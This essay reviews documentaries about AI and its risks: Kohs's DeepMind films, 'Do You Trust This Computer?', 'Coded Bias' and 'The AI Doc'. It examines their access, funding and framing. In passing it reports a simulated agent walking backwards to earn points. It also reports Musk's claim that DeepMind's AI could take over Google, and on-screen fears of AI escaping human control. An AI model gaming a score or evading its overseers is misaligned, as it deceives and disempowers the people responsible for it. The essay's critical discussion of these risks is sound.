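# Greg Kohs's DeepMind films and other documentaries about AI and its risks

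## Who made "AlphaGo" and "The Thinking Game", and what access did they have?

"AlphaGo" (2017) and "The Thinking Game" (2024) are feature-length documentaries about the artificial intelligence company DeepMind. The American director Greg Kohs shot both inside the company, with the cooperation of its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Several other documentaries from the same years are warnings about AI. "Do You Trust This Computer?" (2018) is mainly about AI that people may fail to control, and "Coded Bias" (2020) is about automated systems that treat some groups of people worse than others. Two more films, "The AI Doc" and "Ghost in the Machine", followed in 2026. Unlike most makers of such films, Kohs had years of access to a leading laboratory. How he got that access and who funded his work affect how far viewers can rely on what he shows.

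### DeepMind, Go and proteins

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human ability across a wide range of tasks. Its researchers started with games. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a games programmer, and a game gives a learning program a clear score to improve.

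Go is a board game about 3,000 years old. Its rules are simple, but it has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer can win by checking every line of play. Expert players and AI researchers had thought computers were at least ten years from mastering the game, according to *AlphaGo*, Hollander's programme note for the Tribeca Festival in New York. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in a five-game match in Seoul for a million-dollar prize, and won four of the games.

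The later film's main story is about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. They test their methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), whose organisers hand out sequences and score the predictions against structures found by experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold scored above 90 out of 100, and many scientists declared the problem solved. DeepMind later released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

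### Greg Kohs before DeepMind

Kohs had no scientific training. He studied American studies at the University of Notre Dame and, about a year after graduating, joined NFL Films, which makes films about American professional football. In a decade there he wrote, directed and edited, shot ten Super Bowls and won ten Emmy awards, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *Filmmaker seeks to capture the soul*. In one job, called "weasel cam", he scurried around the stadium with a camera, looking for emotion away from the play.

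Kohs moved into television commercials in 2001. SHOOTonline's *Filmmaker is a 10-time NATAS Sports Emmy winner*, a trade notice that predates the first DeepMind film, lists Google among his clients, along with Apple, Nike and Disney. Google was therefore already his client when the DeepMind job came up.

Kohs's independent documentaries are close, patient portraits of people he likes, which makes him an unlikely choice for an investigation. "Song Sung Blue" (2008) follows a couple with a Neil Diamond tribute act, and Kohs has said that he made it hoping to help them. "The Great Alone", about the sled-dog racer and cancer survivor Lance Mackey, took seven years. Kohs spent roughly half of that time persuading Mackey to take part, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Alumnus wins prize for documentary on cancer surviving sled dog racer*.

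### From a match recording to two features

In Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, an interview from February 2025, the producer Gary Krieg said that "AlphaGo" began when Hassabis asked Google Creative Lab, the in-house creative team where Krieg worked, to send a camera crew to the coming tournament in Seoul. Krieg had met Kohs on Nike commercials, and the Lab's staff trusted Kohs because he had worked for them before. They decided to send the crew to London as well, in the weeks before the match, to film "code lock", when the engineers stop changing the program. Krieg said that by the second day in Seoul the crew knew they had a feature film. The finished film goes beyond the match, with scenes in Oxford and the backstreets of Bordeaux.

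Accounts of how the second film started differ a little. According to The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report by Ben Cohen, Hassabis approached Kohs and asked how one would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project. The newspaper places this nearly a decade before January 2026, which would put it close to the Go match. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that after he and Krieg began following AlphaGo, they "took up a mission" to keep filming behind the scenes at DeepMind. These accounts may both be true, since Hassabis could have suggested the idea before Kohs took it up.

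The comparison shows that Hassabis expected the work to matter historically and wanted it filmed as it happened instead of reconstructed afterwards. But the Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a flattering film, because it produced a weapon. The Vancouver festival's programme note, VIFF's *The Thinking Game*, took up this darker side of the comparison by likening Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory.

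The Express Tribune says filming ran from 2018 to 2024, while Google says it lasted five years. Kohs's account fits a 2018 start. He said that within the first year the crew came across a "ragtag" group of researchers working on protein folding, read up on the problem and realised that a solution might win a Nobel Prize. They pinned a card with a doodle of a medal to their planning board and code-named it "ABBA" to avoid jinxing the result. When Hassabis asked what the card was, they told him only that it was ABBA. Krieg, however, remembered that on the first day with the AlphaFold team the problem looked insurmountable and nobody was thinking of prizes.

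The best reason to value Kohs's footage as a historical record is that he filmed the researchers' frustration as it happened, before anyone knew how the work would turn out. The film is still not a fair sample of the laboratory's work. Kohs said that DeepMind had many research threads going, and the released film is built around one that succeeded spectacularly. If the protein project had failed, the film might have been very different, or might not have been made.

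### Access and its conditions

In the same interview, Kohs said the crew had "full access to the lab", with clearance for any part they wanted to visit, but he was not allowed to tell one group of researchers what he had seen another group doing. The Express Tribune adds that his clearance covered secure areas hidden even from some of the staff. Much of the filming took place away from the office, during Hassabis's commutes and at his home, where Hassabis often worked between ten at night and four in the morning with Kohs filming alone.

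This is far more access than a visiting journalist gets. It also gave Kohs confidential company information, and someone had to decide before release how much of it the public could see. Neither Kohs nor Krieg said in the interview who made that decision.

The science was the other barrier, and Kohs called himself "clueless" on much of it. When he heard an unfamiliar term while filming, he would look it up in his hotel room or go back over the meeting transcript. His favourite request to the researchers was "Explain it to me like a five-year-old." Over time he and Krieg learned almost too much, and test audiences could not follow their early cuts, so they took some of the science out.

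Kohs largely filmed faces instead. In a director's statement in Elon University's *'The Thinking Game' award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*, he wrote that a room full of scientists would sometimes fall silent for several minutes, each person lost in thought. He filmed their furrowed brows and pursed lips to connect the audience with the science, using the same approach in the meeting room as the weasel cam had on the sidelines.

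Hassabis had encouraged this emphasis. Krieg recalled that Hassabis told the filmmakers early on, "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Krieg liked the advice, and it is good advice for a storyteller, but it is also the clearest known case of the subject steering the film's content. Viewers who hear why a laboratory is pursuing AGI are hearing the laboratory's own reasons, and they would need to know a good deal about how it does the work to judge whether it is doing so safely.

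### Money, credits and the final cut

Who started a film, who paid for it, who had editorial control and who distributed it are separate questions. It is clear how "AlphaGo" started. Hassabis made the request, the crew came through Google Creative Lab, and the filmmakers came up with the idea of a feature while on location. The credits for the two films show how the teams changed.

| | "AlphaGo" | "The Thinking Game" |
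|---|---|---|
| Production companies | Moxie Pictures, Reel As Dirt | Across the Pond Productions, Reel As Dirt, Cityspeak Films |
| Producers | Gary Krieg, Josh Rosen, Kevin Proudfoot | Gary Krieg, with Greg Kohs as co-producer |
| Executive producers | Dan Levinson, Robert Fernandez | Tom Dore, Jonathan Fildes |
| Director and cinematographer | Greg Kohs | Greg Kohs |
| Editor | Cindy Lee | Steven Sander |

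The credits for "AlphaGo" at Tribeca and on the production company's page, Moxie Pictures' *AlphaGo*, don't name a funder. In Krieg's story, Google's own creative team sent the crew, so Google probably paid for at least the original recording. This is an inference, and it doesn't establish who paid to turn the footage into a 90-minute feature.

The funding and ownership of "The Thinking Game" are clearer. The Express Tribune states that Google funded the production and kept the copyright. This account is second-hand, but there is good reason to believe it because the newspaper favors the film. It argues that critics who call the film advertising "miss the point", so it had no motive to invent a fact that helps them.

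The film's two executive producers also appear to have had ties to DeepMind. The Webby Awards' *DeepMind*, an entry for the company's podcast, lists a Jon Fildes of DeepMind as commissioner and executive producer. He is very likely the film's Jonathan Fildes, which would mean that an employee of the film's subject helped oversee it as an executive producer. Ads of the World's *Fort Box* (2019), the credits for a Google advertisement, lists a Tom Dore as head of production at the agency Across the Pond, which shares its name with one of the film's production companies. According to its own profile in APA's *Across the Pond*, the agency "started life inside Google", and Deep Tech Week's directory entry *Across the Pond* lists Google DeepMind as a client. Together, the evidence suggests that DeepMind and one of its regular suppliers supervised the production, with Kohs and Krieg as the filmmakers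 under them.

The public evidence does not establish whether that supervision amounted to editorial control. The published credits do not settle who had the final cut of either film, and the subject did not come up in the 2025 interview. An "executive producer" may do anything from signing off invoices to approving every scene. Kohs and Krieg talk about the early cuts as their own, and The Express Tribune writes that Hassabis trusted the director's instinct for emotion over corporate messaging, though a contract might have set different terms. Google could also have had influence without a formal veto. As the copyright owner, it could have declined to release a film it disliked, and everyone in the editing room would have known that.

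The complaint that "The Thinking Game" resembles a corporate video has a basis in how the company made it, whatever one thinks of the finished film. But none of this shows that anyone at Google removed a scene.

### Release

"AlphaGo" was released in a fairly ordinary way for an independent documentary. It premiered at the Tribeca festival in April 2017, and the New York company Submarine handled sales. It opened in New York cinemas on 29 September and in Los Angeles the following month. Netflix distributed it, and it later became free to watch on YouTube.

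Tribeca showed "AlphaGo" again in 2024 as a retrospective, the same year "The Thinking Game" premiered there on 7 June. The Tribeca Festival page *The Thinking Game* lists three screenings. The premiere came four months before the Nobel announcement, so the filmmakers had finished their story of a scientific triumph before the prize confirmed it. The film then played at the Vancouver and Tallinn festivals, and Elon University in North Carolina held one of the first American campus screenings on 17 October, the week after the announcement. Paid streaming on Amazon, iTunes and Google began on 7 February 2025, and a limited run in British cinemas began on 21 March. The ROCO Films page *The Thinking Game* offers schools and other groups licenses for screenings and classroom copies.

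To mark five years of AlphaFold, Google announced that "The Thinking Game" would be free on Google DeepMind's YouTube channel from 25 November 2025. Its public view count there passed 200 million within weeks, so most people who have come across the film probably did so on a channel that belongs to the company it is about.

Google DeepMind has changed since Kohs stopped filming. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chair and the chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, as he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and reports to Pichai. Jumper has left for Anthropic, a rival company. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a union drive, protests over a Pentagon contract and staff fears about losing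 independence. Google replies that DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy.

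## What do the two films say about AI's promise and its dangers?

In Kohs's two films, DeepMind's staff worry about losing a Go match and failing at biology, but they succeed at both Go and biology. Kohs uses these successes to make a case for AI. In "AlphaGo", he argues that people can lose to a machine and be better for it. In "The Thinking Game", he argues that a company pursuing AGI has already done a great deal of good along the way. He spends some time on AI's dangers in each film, but he rarely lets anyone press the company about them.

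### "AlphaGo" as a sports film

The first person to lose to AlphaGo was Fan Hui, the European champion, who had left China for France at 18. Hassabis emailed to invite him to London to see an "exciting Go project". Fan thought the researchers might want to scan his brain, but they wanted him to play their program. He expected to win because his opponent was "just a program", and he lost all five games. He went out alone for air and stayed away for about an hour, while the team wondered whether he would come back. "I don't understand myself anymore", he says in dialogue transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*. When the result became public, people belittled him online, and his wife told him to stay off the internet. DeepMind then asked him to return as an adviser, and he accepted, taking the offer as a mark of respect.

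Fan's change of sides sets the pattern for the film, in which defeat humiliates a player and then teaches him something. It also gives Kohs his most likeable narrator. Fan explains Lee Sedol's losses to the audience with feeling, but he is on the winning side.

AlphaGo had three main parts: a "policy network" that proposed plausible moves, a "value network" that estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search that looked ahead, often by 50 or 60 moves. It first learned to imitate 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then played itself millions of times. Fan soon found a serious weakness. In some positions AlphaGo became what the team called "delusional" and mistook a dead group of stones for a living one, or the reverse. The programmers ran out of time to fix this before they froze the code. In a test the week before, AlphaGo had lost a game in a way that would have looked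 foolish in public. Both sides therefore went into the match with something to lose, but Lee didn't know this yet and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

Lee resigns the first game. In the second, while he is outside smoking, AlphaGo plays move 37, a stone on the fifth line, where professionals would never put it. One commentator thinks it is a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. Lee comes back, thinks for more than twelve minutes where he would normally take one or two, and eventually loses. After the third defeat, which decides the match, he apologises to the audience. One member of the winning team says "I couldn't celebrate", and Hassabis, a games player himself, admits to feeling ambivalent.

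In game four Lee finds move 78, a wedge into territory that had looked safe for AlphaGo. The program's estimate of its chances collapses, and it starts to play moves that baffle everyone in the building. The team later finds that AlphaGo had given the wedge a probability of 0.007 per cent, about as unlikely as move 37. Lee says that he has never been congratulated so much for winning one game. Crosbie writes in *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'* that at the Tribeca premiere Kohs said of this win, "That's when I knew I really had a film." Krieg had been sure much earlier, but Kohs seems to have thought that the story needed Lee to win a game.

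The Los Angeles Times' *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* attributed the film's excitement to Kohs's years at NFL Films. Crosbie reports that the film reminded a member of the premiere audience of boxing, and adds that Rocky also loses in his first film. A boxing film can still work when its hero loses, because the audience judges him by how he fights. AlphaGo has no face, so the camera has only Lee to watch. The programmer Aja Huang sits opposite him and places AlphaGo's moves on the board, and Lee looks up at him out of habit but learns nothing.

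After AlphaGo wins the fifth game, speakers in the film discuss the lessons of the match. Professionals had puzzled over the program's "slack" moves, which gave up territory it could have taken. AlphaGo played them because it maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, whereas people tend to treat a big lead as a safe one. One speaker expects this to influence Go for a thousand years. Another says move 37 led to move 78, because playing the machine gave Lee a new way of seeing the game.

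The first lesson is sound. The second is less certain, because the film also contains a simpler explanation for Lee's win in game four. Fan had found before the match that AlphaGo misjudged certain positions, and Lee steered it into one. He may have won because of this weakness, whether or not the program had taught him anything.

The film's direct discussion of AI risk is short and comes after game two. One speaker complains that any conversation about what could go wrong comes with a picture of the Terminator. Another says current AI is closer to "a smart washing machine", a comparison that is now out of date. Someone concedes that developers might miss the point at which their systems become dangerous. The proposed remedy is a working group in which the big research companies would agree on good practice. The Movie Browser lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees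 in the cast. Both are known for writing about existential risk, the risk that AI or another cause brings about human extinction or an equally permanent loss, so Kohs had access to people who could have said much more.

### Three readings of Lee's defeat

Joshua Speiser, reviewing "AlphaGo" for Film Threat in 2018, fully accepted the film's hopeful view. He saw it as reversing the usual story of a machine that masters its maker, because here the machine makes the human players stronger. His best evidence is Lee's closing remark, "I feel thankful I've found the reason that I play Go."

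A few months earlier, in October 2017, The Verge's *How will we face being defeated by machines?* had praised the honesty of the people on screen but doubted that their experience would carry over to anyone else. Lee knew who his opponent was, what the rules were and when the contest would end. A worker whom automation threatens is more likely to meet it as a star rating that nobody will discuss, or as an algorithm that nobody can explain. The reviewer also found the music as pushy as a reality show's, telling viewers when to be nervous and when to feel relieved. (Speiser and the Los Angeles Times both liked the score.)

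The philosopher Carissa Véliz did not see the film until October 2019. In *A Sad Victory*, published on Practical Ethics, she wrote that she had followed the match in the news without much emotion, but was astonished by the sadness of nearly everyone on screen. To her, it did not look like a victory for humanity, as defeating a disease would. She wrote that the sadness was perhaps only sympathy or nostalgia, but that it might be "a kind of warning" that new technology does not always improve lives.

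The Verge has the strongest argument of the three. Speiser is right about what Fan and Lee say, but they are only two elite players, one of them was working with DeepMind, and Kohs stopped filming before anyone could know how unbeatable programs would affect their profession. Véliz's reaction is harder to weigh. She felt little when she read the result but a great deal when she watched Kohs's film, so some of the sadness must come from his close-ups and music. Still, the programmers look uncomfortable on camera, even though they had every reason to look pleased.

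Véliz ended her post by saying that AlphaGo and programs like it had yet to prove that they made people's lives better. A reader replied that AlphaGo was a toy application of deep learning, and that the method had great potential to improve people's lives. Kohs's next film makes more or less the same argument.

### From Atari to proteins

"The Thinking Game" opens with Hassabis saying his life's goal is to solve AGI and, along the way, use AI to solve the world's hardest scientific problems. The rest of the film presents evidence that the plan works.

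It starts with Atari video games. DeepMind gave a program only the pixels on the screen and the score, not the rules. For a long time the program could not win a single point at Pong, and the founders wondered whether they were wrong. Three months after it first scored, no human could beat it. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, it learned to tunnel round the side and let the ball bounce along behind the wall. The same method later learned to play roughly 50 games. AlphaZero, which came after AlphaGo, used no human games. It could start the morning playing chess at random, be superhuman by teatime and be the strongest chess player ever by dinner.

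Kohs then uses a story from Hassabis's childhood to explain why the work matters. At about twelve, Hassabis played a former Danish champion for ten hours in a church hall in Liechtenstein and resigned, exhausted, in a position he could have drawn. His opponent laughed and showed him the move. Feeling sick, Hassabis looked at the hundreds of players in the hall and thought that their combined brain power might cure cancer if someone could connect it. At Cambridge, his friend Tim Stevens told him about protein folding.

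The film uses AlphaFold to show AI's promise. At its first CASP contest, in 2018, AlphaFold made the most accurate predictions for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins and beat the runner-up by nearly 50 per cent, but biologists still could not use the results. One team member says they were "the best in the world at a problem the world's not good at". Hassabis formed a "strike team", which rebuilt the system and spent the 2020 lockdown working on targets that included a coronavirus protein. After the winning result, Hassabis hears in a meeting that the team could predict every known protein within a month, and he asks why they don't do that and give the answers away. A scientist calls the released structures "gifts to humanity".

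The film is a very good account of research, but its argument about AGI has two gaps. First, AlphaFold is a specialised system. The film shows DeepMind's standard methods failing on proteins ("the problem laughs at you"), after which the team brought in people who knew biology and drew on half a century of laboratory data. AlphaFold's success is strong evidence that specialised AI can help science, but much weaker evidence about AGI. Second, Hassabis chose to give the protein structures away, but nothing about the technology required this, and a company could keep the next discovery to itself or sell it.

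Viewers can easily miss the difference between AlphaFold and AGI. Mansel Stimpson, reviewing the film for Film Review Daily, wrote that Hassabis hoped AGI would predict protein structures, as if AlphaFold were AGI. Hassabis is more careful in the film, calling AlphaFold something useful made "on the way to AGI".

### The passages on danger

| Time in the film | Subject | Who speaks | Length | Challenge to DeepMind |
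|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:34 and 2:45 | Alarm about AI, an "arms race", the first global safety summit | News clips | 30 seconds | None |
| 19:47 | A race between countries after AlphaGo, compared with the shock of Sputnik | Commentators and company voices | 50 seconds | None |
| 34:14 | Military use, surveillance, loss of control, the atomic bomb | DeepMind staff, commentators, an interviewer, Hassabis | 3½ minutes | The bomb comparison and one question about Google |
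| 1:00:23 | AGI arriving before people are ready | DeepMind staff | 20 seconds | None |
| 1:04:19 | Values, human-like machines, lost jobs, disinformation, government | DeepMind staff and commentators | 2¾ minutes | Protesters shout "Pause AI!" |
| 1:18:02 | Speed and responsibility, mixed with hope | DeepMind staff and commentators | 2 minutes | None |

Together these passages fill about ten minutes of an 84-minute film, including the game commentary that Kohs cuts into the longest of them.

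That passage accompanies a live match of the war game StarCraft between DeepMind's program AlphaStar and the professional player MaNa. A researcher says people who grew up with games may not notice how military this looks to the public. Others warn of stronger surveillance and wars too fast for humans to follow, and one asks how people could keep power forever over something much more powerful than they are. A machine-generated summary of the YouTube release also lists fears that AI could outsmart researchers and subdue humanity with weapons people cannot understand.

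An interviewer then reminds Hassabis that Google promised, when it bought DeepMind, to keep the company's technology out of military surveillance. He replies that technology is "neutral in itself", that its users make it good or bad, and that autonomous weapons are a very bad idea. Less than two minutes earlier, another speaker says that all technologies point in certain directions, and that nobody can look at gunpowder and make only a firecracker. The two disagree about whether technology is neutral, but Kohs never brings their views together. No one asks who could hold Google to its promise, a question that later staff protests over the Pentagon contract made urgent.

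A commentator then makes the harshest comparison, likening DeepMind to the Manhattan Project and Hassabis to Oppenheimer, "unleashing a new force upon humanity". The reply seconds later is that Oppenheimer and his colleagues got caught up in the excitement and thought about the morals too late, and that scientists should first study a powerful technology under controlled conditions. At that moment MaNa, the human player, beats AlphaStar. Everyone shakes hands, and the scene loses its tension before anybody has said what controlled conditions would involve.

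Something similar happens in the second long passage. Its speakers ask whose happiness an AGI should serve and who will govern it, and one fears that humanity is getting worse at global coordination. But one of them says that AGI is coming "whether we do it here at DeepMind or not". If that is true, the only choice left is who builds it, and there looks to be a strong case for a careful company building it quickly. The protesters evidently reject that premise, but the film includes only two words from them. Within a minute Hassabis is telling his staff to "go as fast as possible". He is talking about protein folding, where haste could do little harm, but the cut makes the speakers' concerns about AGI seem like a reason to move faster.

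### Is it a corporate video?

The Guardian's review of March 2025 said the film had a flavour of "corporate video" and left out important dimensions. Next Best Picture's review was much harsher, giving the film two out of ten, calling it an advertisement and complaining that the critics in it get only snippets. The table supports the complaint about snippets. The reviewer also quotes a line about having the tallest ladder when you are going to the moon, mistaking it for an empty reply to those critics. In the film, the line is a DeepMind researcher's joke about how useless the first AlphaFold was.

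By contrast, Stimpson called the film an honest account that "never descends to being propagandist". He argued that Kohs set out to look back on a decade of research and was not obliged to include a debate about abuse. The Reviews Hub took a middle position, describing the film as "ultimately" celebratory but with "muted warnings".

Stimpson is right that the film shows failure honestly. The Pong program can't score, a simulated humanoid learns to walk backwards because that earns enough points, AlphaStar loses in public and the first AlphaFold is no use to biologists. But these are all engineering failures, and most lead to a success. Nobody at DeepMind is shown making an ethical mistake, losing an argument with Google or regretting a decision about safety.

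The film's dialogue leaves out some subjects and barely mentions others. Nobody says "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" or "Gemini", the name of Google's own family of chatbot models. Large language models come up once, as an inspiration for the StarCraft-playing program. Filming dates can't explain these omissions, because the film includes news of the global safety summit held in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The film spends about 18 seconds on workers whom AI may displace. Its only reference to algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors or unfair results that fall on some groups more than others, is a remark that these systems learn from human data, "for all the good and the bad". It never mentions Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders.

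The film gives a little more attention to who controls the company. Just before the sale to Google, a friend of Hassabis wonders whether any commercial owner would give the research time. Hassabis then explains that DeepMind could run independently in London, do "pure research" and not deal with products. Nobody returns to the subject. The film premiered after the 2023 merger, so its picture of the company was already out of date.

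Kohs presents AlphaFold as a stage on the road to AGI and ends the film with AGI "on the horizon", so he needed to show the commercial race. A film only about AlphaFold could reasonably have skipped most of it. The "corporate video" charge is fair for his portrait of the company but not for his scenes of scientists at work.

### Hassabis's warnings outside the film

Hassabis has since been franker about that race in public than he is in "The Thinking Game". At Stanford in June 2026, he said that what may be the most powerful technology humanity ever creates is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep pace. He said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times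 faster. The film makes the same comparison in its few seconds on lost jobs, but gives no estimate. The World Economic Forum reported that Hassabis called the time after AGI "uncharted territory" in a conversation at Davos with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) introduced a 15-minute video from August in which Hassabis explains why he worries about AI going rogue. The first of the two worries he begins with is that bad actors, from individuals to nation states, will use tools meant for curing diseases to do harm. "The Thinking Game" covers that danger fairly well. Its only material on AI escaping its makers' control is the one unanswered question about keeping power forever and a remark that governments would hold emergency meetings if they heard that a superior alien civilisation was on its way.

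Some of the difference is due to timing, since Kohs finished the film in 2024 and AI has advanced a lot since then. But the race was already well known. One of DeepMind's own people says on camera, "It really feels like we're in a race to AGI", and nobody asks what the company might be tempted to skip because of it.

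## How do documentaries made outside the laboratories treat the dangers?

A director outside the AI laboratories is free to ask the questions that Kohs did not ask, but may struggle to find someone to answer them. Chris Paine made DeepMind the most frightening company in "Do You Trust This Computer?" without showing anyone who worked there. Daniel Roher got the heads of three laboratories on camera for "The AI Doc", but questioned them gently. These outside films also had interested backers, since each had help from someone who appears on screen and wants viewers to take a particular view of AI.

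### "Do You Trust This Computer?"

Paine was known for "Who Killed the Electric Car?" when he made this film in 2018. It has 26 speakers in 78 minutes, and Paine also uses plenty of news footage and film clips, so the speakers average less than three minutes each. Two "Terminator" clips follow the opening title. Jonathan Nolan, a creator of the television series "Westworld", then complains that Hollywood has cried wolf so often that the public has stopped listening, and a clip from "WarGames" follows.

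After passages on data collection, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, Paine turns to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. His main example is DeepMind, according to the film's dialogue list (The Film Collaborative, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, 2018). At a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell shows the guests DeepMind's program learning Atari games. If your newborn baby did this by late afternoon, Russell says, you would think it was possessed and send it back. In "The Thinking Game", Kohs presents the same research as the founders' first great success.

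Elon Musk goes further than Russell. He says DeepMind's system "can win at any game" and plays at superhuman speed, but he doesn't mention its early failures at Pong. He also says that DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers to save energy, and that "a little software update" could make it an "unintentional Trojan Horse" that takes over the whole company. He offers no evidence that an energy-saving program could do this, and nobody from DeepMind appears in the film to reply.

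The film has a better argument that doesn't depend on DeepMind. Musk says AI needn't be evil to destroy humanity, since people who build a road over an anthill don't hate ants. Russell gives a more careful version, in which a machine told to cure cancer does so in a way that conflicts with other things people care about. For viewers who think this is far off, he points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next morning and worked out a chain reaction within months. That is a good reason to distrust experts who say something will never happen, but it isn't evidence of how close superintelligence is. Musk does give a figure, "We have five years", and those five years ended in 2023.

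Anderson (2018), in *Do You Trust this Computer?*, wrote that the film offers warnings and no solutions. The film does include a few solutions, but Paine doesn't examine them. Thousands of researchers sign a letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a closing card criticizes the industry for having "almost no regulations". Musk wants people to merge with AI. He also wants AI "democratized", because he thinks a small group that owned a superintelligence could take over the world and the machine might become "an immortal dictator". But Russell has already warned that one person with a little program could use autonomous weapons to attack large numbers of people. Spreading powerful AI widely might make that danger worse, and Paine never asks Musk about it.

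Musk also helped the film find an audience. He promoted it on Twitter and, according to BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018), said he was "paying for it to be seen to the world for free this weekend". There is no sign that he paid for the production or had any editorial control. But he had been a main subject of Paine's earlier film "Revenge of the Electric Car", and he had co-founded OpenAI, a rival of DeepMind. Nobody on screen mentions Neuralink, his brain-implant company, though its purpose is also to merge people with AI, as GeekWire noted.

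The film is dedicated to the physicist Stephen Hawking, another prominent voice on AI risk, who had died that March. Reviewers thought the subject deserved more depth. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* called the film a lively introduction but "breezy to a fault". VICE's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* made the more serious complaint that Paine doesn't press the business people he interviews. Rana el Kaliouby shows schoolchildren software that reads their expressions, and nobody mentions that her company developed it to sell things to people more effectively. Sean Gourley warns about lost jobs without having to discuss the AI company he runs. Kohs is similarly soft on DeepMind, although Paine, unlike Kohs, had no laboratory to keep happy.

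In the film's *Director's Statement*, Paine described his goal as a story spanning "the past, present, and future", which helps explain the pace. He does better when he stays with someone at work, and one surgeon's story shows a small, believable loss of human control that has already happened. Enrique Jacome performs about 150 hysterectomies a year, nearly all with a robot, and admits he is uncomfortable that he no longer remembers how to open patients.

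### "Coded Bias"

Shalini Kantayya's "Coded Bias" (2020) is about harm that automated systems already do. It begins with Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, who found that software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

Buolamwini's experience with one program could have been bad luck, so she tested the problem more systematically. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru examined commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Standard test collections contained mostly light-skinned faces, which could hide failures on darker ones, so they gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared results by both gender and skin type. The programs misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but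 no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Their overall accuracy of roughly 88 to 94 per cent had concealed this gap.

Those figures describe products on sale in 2017, and all three companies had reduced the errors by a repeat audit in 2019. The test also covered only gender classification, which is a different task from finding a face in a picture, as in the mask episode, or matching a face to a name on a police list. *Gender Shades* is strong evidence that face software can fail far more often for some groups than for others, but it doesn't measure how often a particular police system picks out the wrong person.

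Kantayya films people who had no say in the systems used on them. Unlike speakers on superintelligence, they can describe what has already happened to them. In London, campaigners from Big Brother Watch follow a police trial of face recognition and explain to a Black boy why officers have stopped him. A celebrated teacher in Houston gets a low rating from a scoring program, and tenants in Brooklyn fight their landlord's plan to install face recognition.

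However, the stories contain two different complaints. One is that the London police's software may make mistakes, which better data might fix. Buolamwini's error rates support this complaint. The other is about who gets to watch whom. The Brooklyn tenants don't want their landlord to have the power to watch them, and more accurate software would only increase that power. The film's remedies are public research, local bans and federal legislation, and Buolamwini testifies to Congress near the end.

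VICE's *‘Coded Bias’ Is the Most Important Film About AI You Can Watch* recommended the film for classrooms but found this ending anticlimactic, reasonably doubting that hearings would achieve much when Congress had a long record of scolding technology executives to little effect. The reviewer also wished the film had covered Google's dismissal of Gebru, who appears in it. Kantayya can't be blamed for leaving this out, since the film came out in November 2020 and Gebru left the following month (Google called it a resignation).

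Kantayya produced the film through her own company, and PBS and Netflix later showed it. She stays as close to Buolamwini as Kohs does to Hassabis. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign on the film's subject, so she had a cause to promote. The contributors named in PBS's *Coded Bias* are researchers, authors, a journalist, a lawyer and a campaigner, and none represents a company that sells face recognition. But Buolamwini had published a test that the companies could check and repeat.

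### "The AI Doc"

Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, reported that Roher, who had won an Oscar for "Navalny", flatly refused when the producers first asked him to make a film about AI. The producers had become interested after Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, approached them about generative AI. Harris became one of the film's main speakers, and its ending uses his call to action.

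Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, had far more access than Paine. Their team spoke to about 140 people beforehand and filmed more than 40, including Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Silverstein says Musk, who by then ran the AI company xAI, also declined, but two other accounts say he agreed and never turned up.

The film follows Roher as he prepares to become a father and asks people whether they would have a child now. The fullest account of the film is *Movie Review*, by the blogger thezvi, who takes the risk of extinction seriously. The people who fear extinction appear first, and one of them, Jeffrey Ladish, uses the same comparison with ants and a road that Musk had used eight years before. Roher panics and openly asks for a reason to be optimistic. Technology enthusiasts tell him that inventions have improved life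 before and will again. The film then turns to deepfakes, inequality and data centres, then to the race between companies, and finally to the executives. After a hopeful false ending with babies, Roher urges viewers to call their representatives and support an international treaty.

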